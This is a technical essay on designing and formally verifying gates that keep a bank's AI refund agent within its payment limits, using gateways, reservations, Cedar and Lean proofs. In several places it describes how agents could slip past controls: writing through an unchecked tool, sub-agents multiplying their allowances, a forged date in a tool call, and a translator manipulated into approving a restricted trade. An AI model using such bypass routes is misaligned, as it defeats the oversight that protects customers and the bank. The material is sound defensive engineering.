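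The agent framework is the software around the model that passes it text and runs its tool calls. Li and colleagues tested three widely used coding agents and found that the agents had access checks in individual tools, not around the whole program. When one tool blocked a file write, the agent could write the file through another. A bank would make the same mistake if it built the £10,000 limit into its refund tool but not into its tool for reversing fees.

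*Kairos* (2026) also notes that a monitor inside the framework can observe only the actions that the agent declares as tool calls. Its own monitor is at the edge of an isolated environment, where everything going in or out must pass. A monitor there can only estimate where the contents of an outgoing message came from, whereas a framework can record this exactly. *Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) describes a system in which a rule can require that the address in a message came from one designated directory. But the method that system uses to keep the agent away from the rules does not isolate arbitrary Python code, so the monitor would no longer be tamper-proof if the agent could run such code in the same process.

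A gateway is a separate program, preferably on a separate machine, that receives the agent's tool calls and holds the credentials for carrying them out. *APort Vault* (2026), a benchmark of payment authorisation, tested models with and without such a layer. Models made 140 forbidden transfers in 76,842 evaluations without the layer and none in 69,297 with it, where the earlier rate would have produced about 126. The layer still allowed legitimate work, and 25,370 of the evaluations with it contained a successful payment. It denied 187 transfer calls, 148 of them because the recipient was forbidden. The result is strong evidence that the layer applied its rules, but it doesn't show whether a bank's own payment system has a route that bypasses the gateway.

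The core banking system, which keeps the accounts and balances, is much harder to bypass. But it is large and slow to change, and it may not record which employee approved a refund or which case the refund belongs to, so it is better suited to a simple second limit. The bank could pay the agent's refunds from a separate account that holds at most £50,000 and has no overdraft. If the gateway failed, the core system would still reject payments once the account was empty. Refilling the account every midnight would bring back the calendar-day error, so the bank should replace each sum only 24 hours after the agent has spent it.

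Payment networks have limits of their own. FedNow, the US Federal Reserve's instant payment service, lets banks set thresholds on the value and frequency of payments for different groups of customers. Federal Reserve Financial Services' *FedNow® Service launches new risk mitigation features and $1 million transaction limit* announced these thresholds and an increase in the maximum payment from $500,000 to $1 million. But a network can't check whether a refund goes to the account on file, because the bank holds that record. If the customer's account is at the same bank, the refund may never reach a network.

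In *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?*, a September 2025 post on Bank Underground, Denton suggests using the payment system to control agents across the whole economy. The blog publishes the views of Bank of England staff, not those of the Bank. The suggested measures are caps on the value or volume of payments from wallets that agents control, compulsory registration of these wallets, extra review of unusual payments, and powers to cut off an agent in high-risk situations. Denton argues that payments pass through a small number of institutions, which can observe and block them, and that a cap is easy to remove if fears about agents prove exaggerated.

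The proposal would cover agents whose owners set no limits, which no bank's internal gate can do. But a cap on agents' wallets works only if the institution can tell which wallets belong to agents, and some US banks already struggle to tell customers' agents from customers. Denton acknowledges that agents could also hold cryptocurrency outside the usual institutions, although he expects the exchanges that convert it into ordinary money to remain points of control. Caps also don't prevent small mistakes. Denton mentions a journalist's agent that spent $31 on a dozen eggs without asking for confirmation. Few caps would have stopped that purchase, but an approval check outside the agent would have.

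A limited credential works only for payments that meet conditions set in advance. In British banking, for example, a customer can use variable recurring payments to let another company start payments from her account without authorising each one. Under the Open Banking standard, she and the company agree on the limits, and her bank enforces them. *ActWithin* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for agents in AP2, a payment protocol. The user approves a mandate that contains constraints and names the agent's key, and the agent later presents it with the details of a purchase. The merchant, the provider of the payment credential and, where applicable, the network each verify part of what the agent presents.

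A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that can release money only when its conditions are met. ERC-8183, a proposed Ethereum standard for trade between agents, describes contracts that hold a buyer's payment until an evaluator has assessed the work. *SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that the standard was still in draft in early 2026, with limited deployment, and that AP2 had no widely adopted implementation. A smart contract has no access to the bank's customer records unless somebody supplies them, so it could enforce the £10,000 limit more easily than the rule about the account on file.

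For the refund agent, the gateway is the best place for the gate because it is the only one of the six places where a small program can read the request, the approval and the customer's record together. The separate account adds a second limit in case the gateway fails.

### Showing that no other path exists

Published proofs about agents usually assume that every action passes the check. In *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills*, Metere (2026) makes only one structural assumption about the software that runs the agent, which is that it can intercept every tool call before the call reaches another system. Sankar and colleagues prove that their gate allows a call only if the rules permit it, but this supports a claim about what the agent can do only if every call goes through the gate. The bank has to establish that its own systems meet this assumption.

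It is best to start from the money, because a list of the agent's tools covers only the routes that somebody intended. Engineers list every interface that can move money, every credential it accepts, and everyone and everything that can use that credential. For the refund agent, part of the list might look like this:

| Interface | Who can use it now | What the bank changes |
|---|---|---|
| Payment system | the gate | nothing |
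| Old batch upload | any program with a shared password, including the agent's framework | withdraws the password |
| Fee reversals | employees, and the agent through the login it uses to read cases | gives the agent a read-only login |
| Goodwill vouchers | the agent, through a separate tool | sends the tool's calls through the gate |

The list must include actions that move money later, such as setting up a standing order. It must also include requests to employees. If the agent can ask an employee to make a payment, the bank has to decide whether the employee's own limits and checks are enough or whether the request must go through the gate first.

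Engineers then work out what the agent can reach. They start with its tools and credentials, and add everything these allow it to read, run or change. A tool that reads files, for instance, adds every password stored in those files. They repeat this step until nothing new appears. If the final list contains no way to move money except a request to the gate, they have shown that any payment the agent causes must pass the gate. This follows because every payment needs an interface and a credential, and the list includes all those the agent can reach.

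Showing that every action passes the check is manageable only if the agent has narrow tools. An agent that can run any command or program can make every request that its computer can make, so the engineers would have to examine everything that computer can reach. Anderson similarly thought that existing machines could run a system for looking up records securely if users had only the look-up functions and could not write programs. The refund agent needs a tool that reads one customer's transactions and another that requests a refund, not a command line or a general web browser. Sankar and colleagues' gate stops calls to any tool whose effects it cannot determine, and these made up 13% of the calls it stopped in a test of resistance to attack. The bank can further reduce what the engineers must examine by running the agent in an isolated environment whose only outside connection leads to the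 gate.

Agents can also start other agents, called sub-agents, to handle part of a task. In the coding agents that Li and colleagues tested, sub-agents inherited their parent's permissions. If the refund agent started ten sub-agents and each had its own £50,000 allowance, together they could pay out £500,000. A sub-agent should therefore have no credentials or allowance of its own, and its requests should go to the same gate and count towards the same total as its parent's.

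The list of paths is easy to get wrong. *Governed MCP* (2026), which describes a gate inside an operating system, first claimed that all 123 paths went through the gate. A rebuilt test found 59 paths, 43 of which went through it, and the paper withdrew the claim. A bank can expect similar errors, so it should build the list from its actual systems and rebuild it whenever someone adds a tool or a credential.

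The bank cannot find a path missing from the list by reading the gate's log alone. *TrustBound* (Nandi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) compares two histories with identical records, one of which also contains a payment that bypassed the service keeping those records. Any check that uses only the records must give the same result for both. The bank can learn more by comparing the gate's log with the core banking system's, since a refund that appears only in the second bypassed the gate. But this comparison finds the refund only after the money has left, so the bank still needs the list.

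### Evidence the agent cannot write

A gate that every action must pass can still rely on false information. Sankar and colleagues' gate treats the agent's call as untrusted and takes the facts from the system that holds the official records. If a customer's message says that a manager has approved a refund, the claim has no effect, because the gate never counts text that the agent reads as evidence.

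Taking facts from the bank's records is not enough if the agent can change those records. If the refund agent can also update customers' details, it could replace the account on file and request a refund to the new account, and the gate's check would pass because the two numbers match. The same applies to the case record, from which the gate takes the customer number. For each fact in the rules, engineers should therefore check who and what can write it, and remove the agent's write access if it has any.

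The gate doesn't prevent failures elsewhere in the system. Shivakumar and colleagues note that if somebody tampers with a directory the gate relies on, the gate will follow its rules correctly and still use the wrong address. The gate also depends on the bank having identified the customer properly, a task Anderson placed outside the reference monitor's job.

Evidence must also be current. If the gate reads the account on file at 14:10 and the payment goes out at 14:20, the customer may have changed her account in between. The bank can give the customer's record a version number that increases with every change. Just before sending the payment, the gate checks the number again and starts over if it has changed. The record must stay locked from that check until the payment system has accepted the order, because otherwise it could still change between the two.

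### Approvals for one exact payment

An approval is also evidence, so the agent must not be able to create or reuse one. When the refund agent requests £3,000, the gate stores the request and shows it to an employee. The gate should take the details it shows her from the stored request and the bank's records, because if the agent wrote the summary, she could approve one payment while the gate sent another.

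The approver authorises the request under her own login. The gate stores her approval with a digest of the request, a short code calculated from the customer, account, amount and request number. If the digest is well designed, finding a different request with the same code is practically impossible. Before sending the payment, the gate recalculates the digest, checks that it matches the stored one and marks the approval as used. An approval for £3,000 therefore cannot be used for £3,001, a different account or a second payment.

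Sankar and colleagues also tie each approval to the state of the records when the person gave it, so a later change to the relevant records invalidates the approval. *Provable Authority* (2026), a proposed protocol for payments by companies' agents, treats a one-time approval as separate from the agent's general authority. In its example, an agent that may pay up to $5,000 on its own gets approval for a $50,000 payment, and its next request is still subject to the $5,000 limit.

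Banks already use approvals of this kind with customers. Open Banking's *VRP Payments with delegated SCA* (2026) describes a form of recurring payment in which the customer's consent to each instruction is specific to the amount and the payee.

A gate can check that an approval exists, but not that the employee judged the refund correctly. It should also not have to infer consent from a conversation. In Sankar and colleagues' customer-service experiments, a language model stood in for the confirmation screen, and its errors sometimes produced incorrect evidence of consent. A confirmation button that the agent cannot press avoids this problem.

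### When a check cannot finish

A fail-closed gate must refuse when data is missing as well as when it receives an error message, because missing data can make a forbidden action appear permitted. Suppose the database of recent payments fails and returns an empty list. The sum of an empty list is £0, so a gate that refuses only on errors would calculate that the agent had its full £50,000 left. The rule about the account on file has the same weakness. It requires that no other account has replaced the one in the request, and an empty list of changes satisfies that too.

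The gate must therefore distinguish "there were no payments" from "there was no answer". Sankar and colleagues treat an error as a separate result, neither true nor false, and allow a call only if every relevant part of the rules runs without an error. If a failed look-up counted as "false", a rule containing "not" could turn it into "true".

The gate itself can also fail. If it runs as an optional step in the agent's framework, a crash might remove the check, but if it holds the only credential for the payment system, a crash stops all refunds. This inconveniences customers but keeps every limit in force. By contrast, a soft limit, such as a warning that a trader can dismiss, leaves the decision to the person it is meant to restrain.

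### Two payments at the same moment

A gate can apply the right rule to accurate evidence and still let the agent exceed a limit. Suppose the agent has paid out £42,000 in the last 24 hours. Two copies of it are running, and each requests an employee-approved refund of £8,000.

| Step | Request from copy A | Request from copy B | Actually paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | the gate reads £42,000 | | £42,000 |
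| 2 | | the gate reads £42,000 | £42,000 |
| 3 | 42,000 + 8,000 = 50,000, allowed | | £42,000 |
| 4 | | 42,000 + 8,000 = 50,000, allowed | £42,000 |
| 5 | the payment goes out | | £50,000 |
| 6 | | the payment goes out | £58,000 |

Both sums are correct, but the second payment relied on evidence that was no longer true. The error grows with the number of copies. If *n* requests of £8,000 arrive before any payment goes out, the total reaches £42,000 + *n* × £8,000, or £122,000 for ten requests.

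The gate can prevent this by reserving the amount before it sends the payment. It has to check the limit and record the reservation as one indivisible step, so that no other request can read the total in between:

```
lock the allowance
  used = paid in the last 24 hours + reserved
  if used + amount > 50,000, refuse
  otherwise, reserve the amount
unlock the allowance
if reserved, send the payment
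```

Now, when copy A makes its request, £42,000 has been paid and nothing is reserved, so the gate reserves £8,000. When copy B makes its request, £42,000 has been paid and £8,000 is reserved. Another £8,000 would bring the total to £58,000, so the gate refuses the request.

This works for any number of copies. Let P be the amount paid in the last 24 hours and R the amount reserved. The gate adds to R only if P + R stays at or below £50,000. When a payment goes out, its amount moves from R to P and the sum doesn't change. When a payment becomes more than 24 hours old, P falls. P + R therefore never exceeds £50,000, and neither does P.

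The 24 hours must start when the payment goes out. If the gate reserved an amount at 14:00 but the payment system paid it at 14:30, dropping it from the total at 14:00 the next day would free the allowance half an hour early.

*Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) measured the same error in the budgets that companies set for their agents' use of language models. Several sub-agents sharing one budget without a lock overspent in all 30 trials. Three versions with proper controls, including an ordinary counter with a lock, did not overspend in any of their 30 trials. Khan also found the error in 11 of the incident reports he collected. A preliminary check does not prevent the error, because it can reject a request that is too large but does not reserve any of the budget for one that fits (*Agent libOS*, 2026).

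### When nobody knows whether a payment went out

Suppose the gate reserves £8,000, sends the payment order and receives no reply. The payment system may never have received the order, it may be about to pay, or it may have paid and the reply got lost. If the gate releases the reservation, the agent can spend the £8,000 again, and the total could still reach £58,000. If the gate resends the order as a new payment, the customer may receive the money twice.

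The gate should therefore keep the reservation and find out what happened to the payment. Nandi and colleagues describe the necessary order, in which the gate records the payment under a unique number, then records that it is about to send it, and only then sends it. If the gate crashes and restarts, the second record shows that the payment may have gone out, so the gate looks up the payment's number in the payment system instead of sending the payment again.

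It can release the £8,000 only when the payment is certain not to happen. A timeout does not prove this, and neither does a request to cancel, because the payment may go out before the cancellation arrives. *Agent libOS* applies a similar rule to other resources. It releases a reservation if the operation certainly never started, and counts the full reserved amount as used if the outcome is unclear and no better measurement exists. Shivakumar and colleagues' system is simpler and stricter, since every attempt uses up its allowance even if the tool fails. That would be safe for the refund agent, but a few technical failures might leave it unable to pay any refunds for the rest of the day.

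If the payment system confirms the payment, the gate counts it from the time it went out. If it confirms a final rejection, the gate releases the £8,000, and the agent can submit a new request, which needs a new approval. If the payment system cannot give a definite answer, the reservation stays and an employee has to investigate.

Even asking for the status can go wrong when several programs do it at once. In Nandi and colleagues' tests, records conflicted when replies were processed in a different order than the service had retrieved them. They fixed this by making the service fetch each status and update its records as one step. Afterwards, of 84 tests with simultaneous programs, 66 ended with a known outcome, 18 remained pending and none produced a conflict.

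## Proving that the rules and the check are right

A bank that has written its limits as formulas, and has placed a gate where every payment must pass it, can still go wrong in two ways. The rules that the gate evaluates may permit a payment that the formulas forbid, for example because somebody added an exception later. Or the rules may be right, but a bug in the gate makes it apply them wrongly. Ruling out both errors takes two proofs. For a payment *a* and evidence *e*, they form a chain:

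gate allows *a* on *e* ⟹ rules permit *a* on *e* ⟹ *a* is within the limit

The proof about the gate establishes the left arrow, and the proof about the rules establishes the right one. Engineers use different tools for the two proofs because a rule set is short and changes often, while the gate is a longer program that rarely changes.

### Searching for a payment the rules should not permit

Suppose the refund agent's rules began with one permission for refunds up to £10,000. Later, somebody added a second permission for customers in financial hardship and didn't think about the amount. In Cedar, with amounts in whole pounds to keep the example short, the rules are:

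```
permit (principal, action == Action::"pay", resource)
when { context.amount <= 10000 };

permit (principal, action == Action::"pay", resource)
when { context.hardship };
```

Each rule looks reasonable on its own. To test them against the limit, engineers ask an SMT solver for the opposite of what they hope to prove, namely a payment that the rules permit and the limit forbids. In the standard input language for such solvers, the query is:

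```
(declare-const amount Int)
(declare-const hardship Bool)
(assert (or (<= amount 10000) hardship))  ; the rules permit it
(assert (> amount 10000))                 ; it breaks the limit
(check-sat)
(get-model)
```

The solver returns "sat" (satisfiable), with the values amount = 10001 and hardship = true. An amount above £10,000 rules out the first permission, so only the hardship rule can apply, and that rule has no condition on the amount. The solver could equally have returned a payment of £4 million to a customer in hardship.

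The head of complaints has to decide whether the rules or the limit should change. She may reply that she always wanted a higher limit for hardship cases. If she says that the £10,000 limit stands, the engineers could add an amount condition to the hardship rule, but the same mistake could return with the next permission somebody writes. An overriding prohibition is safer:

```
forbid (principal, action == Action::"pay", resource)
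when { context.amount > 10000 };
```

The rules now permit a payment only if one of the permissions applies and the prohibition does not. The engineers add this to the query as a third condition:

```
(assert (not (> amount 10000)))           ; no prohibition applies
```

This time the solver returns "unsat", which means that no values satisfy all the conditions. The result covers every possible amount, with and without hardship, whereas a test would cover only the amounts somebody tried. The bank can also add any number of permissions later without breaking the limit, because the contradiction is between "amount > 10,000" and its negation and doesn't depend on either permission.

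A rule set that permits nothing would also give "unsat", so the engineers should run another query to check that at least one payment is permitted. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* gives an example of a permission that has no effect. One rule permits refunds below $100 for gold customers, and another forbids refunds below $500 for gold and platinum customers. Prohibitions override permissions, so no gold customer gets a refund under the first rule. The hardship rule has no effect either, because the £10,000 prohibition leaves it permitting only payments that the first permission already permits. A query comparing the rules with and without the hardship rule would reveal this, and the head of complaints should be told, because she may believe that hardship customers still get special treatment.

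Such comparisons also catch changes whose effect is easy to misjudge. In another example from the post, a shop permits bulk discounts on orders of at least 50 items, except for limited editions. Somebody then adds a condition that restricts the exception to orders of more than 200 items. An order for 73 limited-edition items now gets the discount, so the rule has become looser, even though the added condition makes it look stricter.

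These answers are reliable only if the rules are translated into logic correctly. Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues (2024), in *How We Built Cedar*, describe Cedar's translation as sound, complete and decidable. Sound means that if the solver finds no counterexample, none exists; complete means that every counterexample it finds is real; and decidable means that a method exists which always reaches an answer. A solver can still run out of time, and the bank should then treat the limit as unproved. Torlak (2026), in *SymCert*, warns that small mistakes in the translation can make an analysis wrong without any warning, and that tests alone rarely catch them. Torlak's remedy is a translator proved correct in Lean. A bank should therefore use such a translator to generate its queries from the rules the gate runs, rather than write them by hand as in this example.

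### From one payment to any number

The queries so far concern one request, but the £50,000 limit applies to a series of payments of any length, and no finite list of payments can cover every series. Engineers can prove by induction that the limit always holds. They show that it holds at the start, and that no single event can take the system from a state within the limit to one outside it.

As before, let P be the amount paid in the last 24 hours and R the amount reserved for payments on their way. The claim is that P + R never exceeds £50,000. Four kinds of event can change these amounts:

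| Event | Condition | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| The gate reserves x | P + R + x ≤ 50,000 | R rises by x |
| A payment of x goes out | x ≤ R | x moves from R to P |
| The payment system finally rejects x | x ≤ R | R falls by x |
| A payment of x becomes 24 hours old | x ≤ P | P falls by x |

For each of the four events, the engineers use the solver to search for a state in which the claim holds before the event and fails after it. A result of "unsat" means that no such state exists. Because the claim holds at the start, when P = R = 0, "unsat" results for all four events prove that it holds after any number of payments.

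If the gate compares the total with £50,000 before adding the new payment, it allows a reservation whenever P + R ≤ 50,000. The solver then finds a counterexample such as P = 49,000, R = 0 and x = 10,000, which brings the total to £59,000.

The claim must also state that R is never negative, a condition people tend to leave out because it seems obvious. The bank cares about P, and P + R ≤ 50,000 guarantees P ≤ 50,000 only if R is not negative. Without that condition, the solver could return P = 60,000 and R = −10,000 as a counterexample. No real gate should ever hold a negative reservation, but the solver uses only the conditions the engineers have written down. The engineers must also show that no event can make R negative, which the conditions x ≤ R in the table ensure.

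The proof also assumes that P is the sum of the last 24 hours' payments and that nothing else changes it. A program that sets P to zero at midnight adds a fifth event, which the four queries don't cover.

### How Amazon checks the program that evaluates Cedar rules

The queries' results hold for the real gate only if its code applies the rules correctly. To address this, Cedar's developers at Amazon Web Services (AWS) write each core component twice, once as a short Lean model that people can read and prove things about, and once as a fast program that customers run, written in the language Rust.

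The model of the final decision takes only a few lines. Disselkoen and colleagues give the whole model as 1,673 lines, about a tenth of the production code. They proved several properties of it:

- A satisfied prohibition always leads to a refusal.
- Without a satisfied permission, the answer is a refusal.
- The order of the rules makes no difference.
- Every function finishes.
- A rule that passes Cedar's validator, which checks rules against a declared format for the data, never causes a type error.

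The repair of the hardship rule depends on the first of these. The validator needed by far the longest proof, at 4,686 lines and 18 person-days, according to AWS's *Lean Into Verified Software Development*. Work on the model and its proofs exposed four bugs in the validator before the proofs were finished. Random testing had missed one that made the validator run forever on certain inputs, because such inputs almost never arise by chance.

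All these proofs are about the Lean model. To check that the Rust program matches it, AWS generates millions of random rules, records and requests each day, runs both versions on them, and compares the answers. Any disagreement means there is a bug in one of the two versions. This method is called differential random testing. Together with related tests of general properties, it found 21 bugs. In one case the two versions counted the length of text differently, and AWS dropped the feature.

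The results depend heavily on which inputs the generator produces. Disselkoen and colleagues found that 35.5% of the conditions from one generator were simply "true" or "false", which tests very little. They wrote another generator that cut the share to 9.7%. They also list nine bugs that random testing missed, all since fixed. In one, the Rust program wrongly evaluated "in", the operator that tests whether somebody belongs to a group. A bank might use "in" to check that an approver is in the complaints managers' group, so a bug like that could break the £2,000 approval limit while every proof about the model remained valid.

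If N independent random tests find no disagreement between the two versions, then with 95% confidence they disagree on fewer than roughly 3/N of the inputs the generator produces, since (1 − 3/N)^N is about 0.05. For three million tests, that is one input in a million. But an attacker who controls the agent can deliberately look for a request that the generator never produces.

Disselkoen and colleagues accepted this weaker link for practical reasons. In 2024, tools for proving Rust programs correct could not handle much of Rust's standard library. Running a Lean version in production would have meant writing all of it in Lean, which few developers know, and tracing failures through automatically generated C code. *Formally Verified Cloud Scale Authorization* describes how another Amazon team instead wrote an engine in Dafny, a language with built-in proof checking, and generated readable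 Java from it. Before deployment, the team still compared the engine's behaviour with 10^15 samples from production, because a proof could not show that their specification matched what the existing system did.

Cedar's error handling can also defeat a limit, even when the program works exactly as proved. If a rule refers to a fact that is missing from the request, Cedar ignores that rule. If a request arrives without paidLast24h, Cedar ignores the prohibition that enforces the £50,000 limit but still applies the permission for payments up to £10,000, so the payment goes ahead with no check on the total. The validator can prevent this, because a rule set that passes validation has been proved to cause no type errors on any request that matches the declared format. The bank therefore has to declare paidLast24h as mandatory, validate every rule set, and make the gate refuse any request that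 does not match the format.

### Cedar as a gate for agents

AWS now sells a service that uses Cedar to control AI agents. *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) announced the service on 3 March. A gateway between the agent and its tools checks each tool call against Cedar rules and refuses any call that no rule permits.

Here the solvers run before the agent does. An administrator can describe a rule in English, and a language model translates it into Cedar. The draft then goes through much the same checks as with the "hard critic" described earlier. According to AWS, one of the tools, Cedar Analysis, turns the rules into formulas for SMT solvers such as CVC5. When the administrator attaches the rules to the gateway, the tool checks them together, and the operation fails if it finds a conflict. The gateway also omits any tool that the rules would always refuse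 from the agent's list. In June 2026 AWS added support for Guardrails, a separate content-filtering product, as reported in Classmethod's *[Update] Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Policy now supports Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2026).

One of the refund rules in AWS's post would be unsafe for a bank to copy. It forbids refunds more than 90 days after the order date, but it takes that date from the tool call. According to the post, the model supplies the contents of a tool call, while facts such as the customer's tier come from an identity token that the model cannot alter. An agent that gave a wrong order date could therefore get a late refund past the rule, unless the refund tool checked the date again. An SMT solver would not detect this flaw, because the rule does forbid late refunds when the date is correct. A bank's gate has to fetch the date from the order record.

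In Computer Weekly's *AWS bets big on Lean programming language to bring mathematical guarantees*, Byron Cook and Shawn Bice of AWS say the service uses Lean to prove that its policy language, Cedar, is correct, and that they have seen nobody else offer this kind of guarantee. The proofs apply to a Lean model of Cedar, and random tests check that the running program matches the model. Neither the proofs nor the tests show that a customer's rules set the right limits or that every payment passes through the gateway.

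### LeanGuard

LeanGuard, by Sankar and colleagues (November 2026), removes the gap between the model and the running program because its gate executes the same Lean definitions that the proofs are about.

Its rules come in three kinds. A *permit* makes an action possible, and the gate rejects any action that lacks one. A *requirement* is a condition that must hold whenever it applies to the action. A *forbid* blocks the action outright. For the refund agent, one permit would cover the tool that pays refunds, and each of the four limits would be a requirement. A forbid could block a tool that the agent must never use, such as one that deletes log entries.

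The gate decides on a context *c*, which consists of the proposed call, the trusted evidence and the history of earlier events. Let Perm, Req and Forb be the permits, requirements and forbids that apply to *c*. The admission formula is:

```
D(c) = allow  ⇔  p(c) holds for at least one p in Perm
                 and r(c) holds for every r in Req
                 and f(c) holds for no f in Forb
                 and ErrorFree(c)
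```

Suppose the agent requests a refund of £3,000 after paying out £31,200 in the last 24 hours. The permit applies. The amount is below £10,000, the new total would be £34,200, the account matches the one on file, and an employee has approved exactly this payment. All four requirements hold, so the gate allows the call. If the database of recent payments fails, ErrorFree is false and the gate refuses. Cedar, by contrast, skips a rule that produces an error, which can let the payment through.

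When no errors occur, requiring "amount ≤ 10,000" has the same effect as forbidding "amount > 10,000". Sankar and colleagues wrote all the prohibitions in their three customer-service rule sets as requirements.

LeanGuard's rules can refer to the past with three operators, "previous", "once" and "since", which work much like those in the refund agent's formulas. A rule can restrict each operator to a time window, or to events that concern the same person, conversation or resource. For example, it can find the previous look-up of a particular order even if the agent has looked up other orders since. The conditions inside the rules are ordinary Lean functions that can inspect several past events, so a bank could write the 24-hour total as one of them.

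The main theorem is about soundness. For every rule set and every context, if LeanGuard returns "allow", the context satisfies what the rules mean:

for all rule sets *S* and contexts *c*: D_S(*c*) = allow ⟹ *c* ⊨ ⟦*S*⟧

Here ⟦*S*⟧ is the meaning of the rules and ⊨ stands for "satisfies". Sankar and colleagues define this meaning separately from the program, because the theorem would be trivial if the rules meant whatever the program does. They use LeanLTL, an existing Lean library for temporal logic. Its operators refer to later events, but the rules refer to earlier ones, so they give it the history in reverse, with the newest event first. "Once" then becomes "eventually", and "since" becomes "until". They prove that the program and this definition give the same answer for every formula and every history, and then extend the result to the whole admission formula.

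This equivalence is stronger than the soundness theorem. A gate that refused every call would satisfy soundness but not equivalence, which also requires the gate to return "allow" whenever the formula holds.

Lean checks the proofs once, when engineers build the rule set, and the gate does not construct proofs while the agent is working. Lean lets an author write "sorry" in place of a missing proof, so a script lists what each published theorem depends on and rejects any that depends on a "sorry" or an unusual axiom. A bank that buys a "Lean-verified" product should ask for the same list.

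Sankar and colleagues state that their guarantee assumes that the evidence is true, the rules are correct and nothing can bypass the gate. These are the other three conditions of the bank's proof. A language model drafted their rules and people corrected them, and no proof would catch a limit that both had missed. The theorem covers whether a confirmation exists and is still unused, but not whether the customer really agreed in conversation or whether the agent's written replies cause harm.

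Some of the software around the proved code is also unproved. In the customer-service tests, LeanGuard stopped 1,702 calls, 72 of them because of how the surrounding code handled the precision of prices. These errors caused refusals, not forbidden payments, but an error in the other direction could give a correct gate false evidence and lead it to allow a forbidden payment. A bug in Lean's compiler could also make the running program behave differently from the definitions in the proofs.

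The soundness theorem does not cover the bank's £10,000 limit, so the bank has to add a theorem about its own rules. If a bank gave LeanGuard only the hardship permission, the gate would correctly apply that rule and allow a refund of £4 million. For the refund agent, the additional proof takes one step, because the admission formula allows a call only if every applicable requirement holds, and one requirement is "amount ≤ 10,000". Sankar and colleagues prove a longer theorem of this kind for a rule set they wrote for a security test. It shows that every admitted call uses a tool with a reviewed description, has a valid grant for each of its effects, and carries an unused confirmation wherever approval is required.

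### The Lean-Agent Protocol

*Type-Checked Compliance* (Rashie, April 2026) proposes another way to apply Lean to financial agents, called the Lean-Agent Protocol. Compliance officers write rules in English, and Aristotle, a theorem-proving model from the company Harmonic, translates them into Lean. Whenever an agent proposes a trade, the system generates a mathematical statement that the trade complies with the rules. The trade goes ahead only if Lean's kernel, the small program that checks proofs, accepts a proof of that statement.

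Refusing by default is sound, but the design gives some refusals a misleading label. If the kernel cannot verify a proof, the protocol treats the action as "refuted", even though the proof search may have failed on a trade that breaks no rule. An audit log shouldn't record a breach that nobody has established.

Rashie claims that verification takes about 5 microseconds, citing Amazon's work on Cedar. That figure is the average time the Lean model of Cedar took to evaluate one test input, which means running a program and involves no proof about that input. Checking all of Cedar's proofs and compiling the models took 185 seconds. The LeanGuard experiments are a closer comparison. Sankar and colleagues had Lean check proofs that tool calls, once corrected, complied with the rules, and the median time was 8 milliseconds, 1,600 times Rashie's figure. That would hardly delay a refund, but it could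 matter a great deal in high-frequency trading, for which Rashie also proposes the protocol.

Rashie answers that the slow work of finding proofs happens in advance. At that stage, engineers can prove a general theorem about every possible trade, but they can't prove that a particular trade is within the limit, because the trade doesn't exist until the agent proposes it. Once they have proved the theorem, the gate only has to calculate, which is how LeanGuard works.

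The legal claims are hardly better supported. Rashie says that the protocol directly satisfies Rule 15c3-5 of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, and guidance or rules from three other US regulators. Rule 15c3-5 requires brokers with market access to have controls "reasonably designed" to manage their risks, including controls that reject orders above preset capital thresholds. A proved threshold could be good evidence for one such control. But the rule also covers documentation and supervision, and Rashie cites no regulator that has accepted the protocol.

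The second half of the paper contains a security analysis, a comparison with two commercial products and a deployment plan, but no experiment. In the first stage of the plan, the system would check past actions without blocking anything and compare its decisions with those of human reviewers. That would be a useful test, and a bank would need the results before it could rely on the design.

The security analysis also undermines the paper's strongest claims, including its conclusion that institutions using the protocol are "absolutely impervious to regulatory violations". Rashie acknowledges that an attacker might get Aristotle to translate a restricted action as a permitted one, in which case the kernel would accept a proof that authorises a violation. As a last defence, the protocol runs its software in an isolated environment. This could stop malicious code from reaching the rest of the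 computer, but it would not stop a wrongly authorised trade, because that trade would go through the interface meant for trades.

### How the rule systems compare

Three other systems also keep the decision outside the model. Progent expresses an agent's permissions as constraints on its tool calls. AgentSpec has its own language for writing rules, each with a triggering event, conditions to test, and what to do if they hold. FORGE uses Datalog, a logic language that derives new facts from known ones. The table follows Sankar and colleagues' description of these systems.

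| System | Language | Use of history | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progent | symbolic constraints | rules constrain the call being made | none that decisions match a temporal logic |
| AgentSpec | its own rule language | an event triggers a test of conditions | none that decisions match a temporal logic |
| FORGE | Datalog | rules read the observable state | a contract: if stated assumptions about that state hold, so does the guarantee |
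| Cedar | its own rule language | none; the gate must supply totals | properties of a Lean model, with tests linking it to the program |
| LeanGuard | Lean | "previous", "once" and "since", with time windows | the running decision procedure matches a temporal logic |
| Lean-Agent Protocol | Lean | current values, such as available capital | one for each action by design, with no reported results |

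For the refund agent, the history column matters most, because two of its four limits depend on earlier events and a third depends on which account is current. Mondl and colleagues, who chose Cedar for their own agents, list rules about the order of actions as future work. A bank that uses Cedar also has to prove that the separate program supplying the total and the approvals is correct. With LeanGuard, the proof covers more of the work, and the bank needs people who can read Lean.

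Sankar and colleagues' comparison of LeanGuard with Progent shows what happens when a check ignores earlier events. Under Progent, 41 calls that LeanGuard's rules forbid took effect, and 23 of them broke a rule about the order of events, for instance by acting on a phone line before identifying the customer. The comparison favours LeanGuard because it judges both systems by LeanGuard's own rules, so it is stronger evidence that order matters in such work than that Progent is a poor system.

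### When model checking is the better tool

Solvers and theorem provers are good at showing that one decision is right for every amount, but they are less convenient when an error arises from the order in which several programs act. Engineers can then use a model checker, which explores every state a simplified version of the system can reach and reports the steps that lead to a breach.

A model checker can find the error that let two copies of the refund agent overspend together. For each copy's request, the gate reads the total, allows the payment and sends it. The three steps of one request can interleave with those of the other in 20 orders. In 18 of them, the gate reads the old total for both requests before either payment goes out, and the agent pays £58,000. The other two are safe because one request finishes before the other begins. Ordinary tests could easily miss the error, because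 each request takes a fraction of a second and two of them seldom overlap in a test. The model checker tries all 20 orders and prints one that fails, which shows engineers where the lock has to go. It is equally useful for checking crashes and lost replies, where people tend to forget a case.

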